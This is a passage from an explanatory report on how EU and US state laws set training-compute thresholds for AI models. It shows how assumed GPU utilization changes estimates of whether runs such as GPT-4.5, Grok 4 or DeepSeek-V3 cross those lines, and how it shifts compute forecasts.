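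The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent providers its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The threshold may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. In May 2026, the Commission's official page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still had the July 2025 text.

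### The 10^26 lines in US states

California and New York use a threshold ten times as high. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can exceed the threshold after its original training run. Most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

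New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) gives the same two thresholds, 10^26 operations for a model and $500 million for a large developer. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, which will start in 2027 according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

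The table shows how long 100,000 H100s would take to reach the EU and US lines, using the 16-bit peak.

| Average utilization | Days to 10^25 FLOP | Days to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3 | 23 |
| 40% | 2.9 | 29 |
| 30% | 3.9 | 39 |
| 20% | 5.9 | 59 |
| 11% | 10.6 | 106 |

If an outsider knows that such a cluster trained a model for 45 days, whether they conclude that the run exceeded 10^26 FLOP depends on the utilization they assume. At 40% the total is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and at 20% it is 0.8 × 10^26. At every utilization in the table, a 20-day run stays below 10^26 and a 120-day run exceeds it.

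An outsider can therefore often avoid choosing a value by calculating the utilization at which a run would just reach the line:

**break-even utilization = threshold / (number of chips × seconds × peak speed per chip)**

Under the middle estimates of cluster size and duration, GPT-4.5 would have needed 15% utilization to reach 10^26 FLOP. Pretraining utilization is usually higher than that, so the model was probably above the threshold. With the smallest cluster and the shortest duration, it would have needed 33%, which leaves the answer uncertain. For Grok 4, Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million H100-hours implies a required utilization of 11%. That would normally be low enough to put the model above the threshold, but the utilization reported for xAI is also 11%.

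### Who has to make the estimate

The developer usually has to estimate the compute, but it rarely needs to guess, because it knows its model's parameter and token counts and can use the counting method. The simple form of that method leaves out attention, but Erben and colleagues put the difference at about 6% for Llama 3.1 405B. Even the highest total worked out earlier for that model, 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is about a fifth above the simple count and within the Commission's 30% margin.

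Utilization matters to a developer mainly before training has finished. If the developer plans to train on a fixed number of tokens, lower utilization than expected makes the run longer but doesn't change the total compute. If it has booked a cluster for a fixed period, a fall in utilization from 40% to 30% cuts the total compute by a quarter.

Regulators, unlike other outsiders, can ask for a closed model's parameter and token counts, but Erben and colleagues still recommend the hardware method as the main one for regulation. It works for any training technique and reveals less about the model, and a cloud provider could confirm roughly how many chips a customer used and for how long. Erben and colleagues want developers to record measured utilization, the clusters used and the length of training, so that nobody has to assume a typical utilization.

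They also suggest calculating both estimates and taking the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower one. This reduces the error from one bad input but doesn't remove it. For DeepSeek-V3, the count gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while assuming 40% of the 8-bit peak gives 7.6 × 10^24. Their harmonic mean is 4.6 × 10^24, still 39% too high. When the two methods disagree this much, it is better to find the mistake than to average the results.

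Some companies have legal duties that depend on how much compute another developer used. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original developer hasn't published that figure, the company may have to estimate it like any other outsider.

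Overestimating the original model's compute could lead a company to ignore duties that apply to it. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which puts the threshold at 1 × 10^24. A company that assumed 40% utilization when the true figure was 20% would put the threshold at 2 × 10^24, and might wrongly conclude that a modification of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP was exempt. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the fixed substitutes that the guidelines provide for companies that can neither find out nor estimate the original compute.

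### Forecasts that fix a utilization

Forecasts of AI progress often assume the same utilization for several years. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development, uses an MFU of 40% for all its FLOP figures. Dean expects the world's stock of AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold per year and the leading company's share of it to grow 1.5-fold per year, so that company's computing power would grow about 3.4-fold per year, or 40-fold from the end of 2024 to the end of 2027.

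If true utilization were 20% in every year, all the FLOP figures would be double their true values, but computing power would still grow by a factor of 3.4 per year. At that rate, it doubles in just under seven months, so the company would reach each level about seven months later than forecast.

A utilization that changes over time affects the growth rate as well:

**growth in useful FLOP/s = growth in peak FLOP/s × growth in utilization**

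If utilization fell steadily from 40% to 20% over the three years, it would drop by about 21% per year. Useful computing power would then grow 2.7-fold per year instead of 3.4-fold, and 20-fold over the whole period instead of 40-fold. If utilization instead rose by 10% per year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for past models, it would reach 53% and total growth would be about 53-fold.

Dean mostly measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by their rated processing performance. This avoids choosing a utilization but assumes that all chips reach the same one. Dean expects NVIDIA's Rubin GPU to have six times the H100's peak 16-bit performance, so it would count as about six H100s. If Rubin reached only 30% utilization on work where an H100 reaches 40%, it would do the work of 4.5 H100s.

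Utilization matters less in forecasts whose other inputs vary more. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. In the median projection, the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold per year. On that trend, if every compute figure were halved, the largest run would reach any given threshold only about five and a half months later. The gap between 10 and 80 models comes from different assumptions about investment and how many models developers train.
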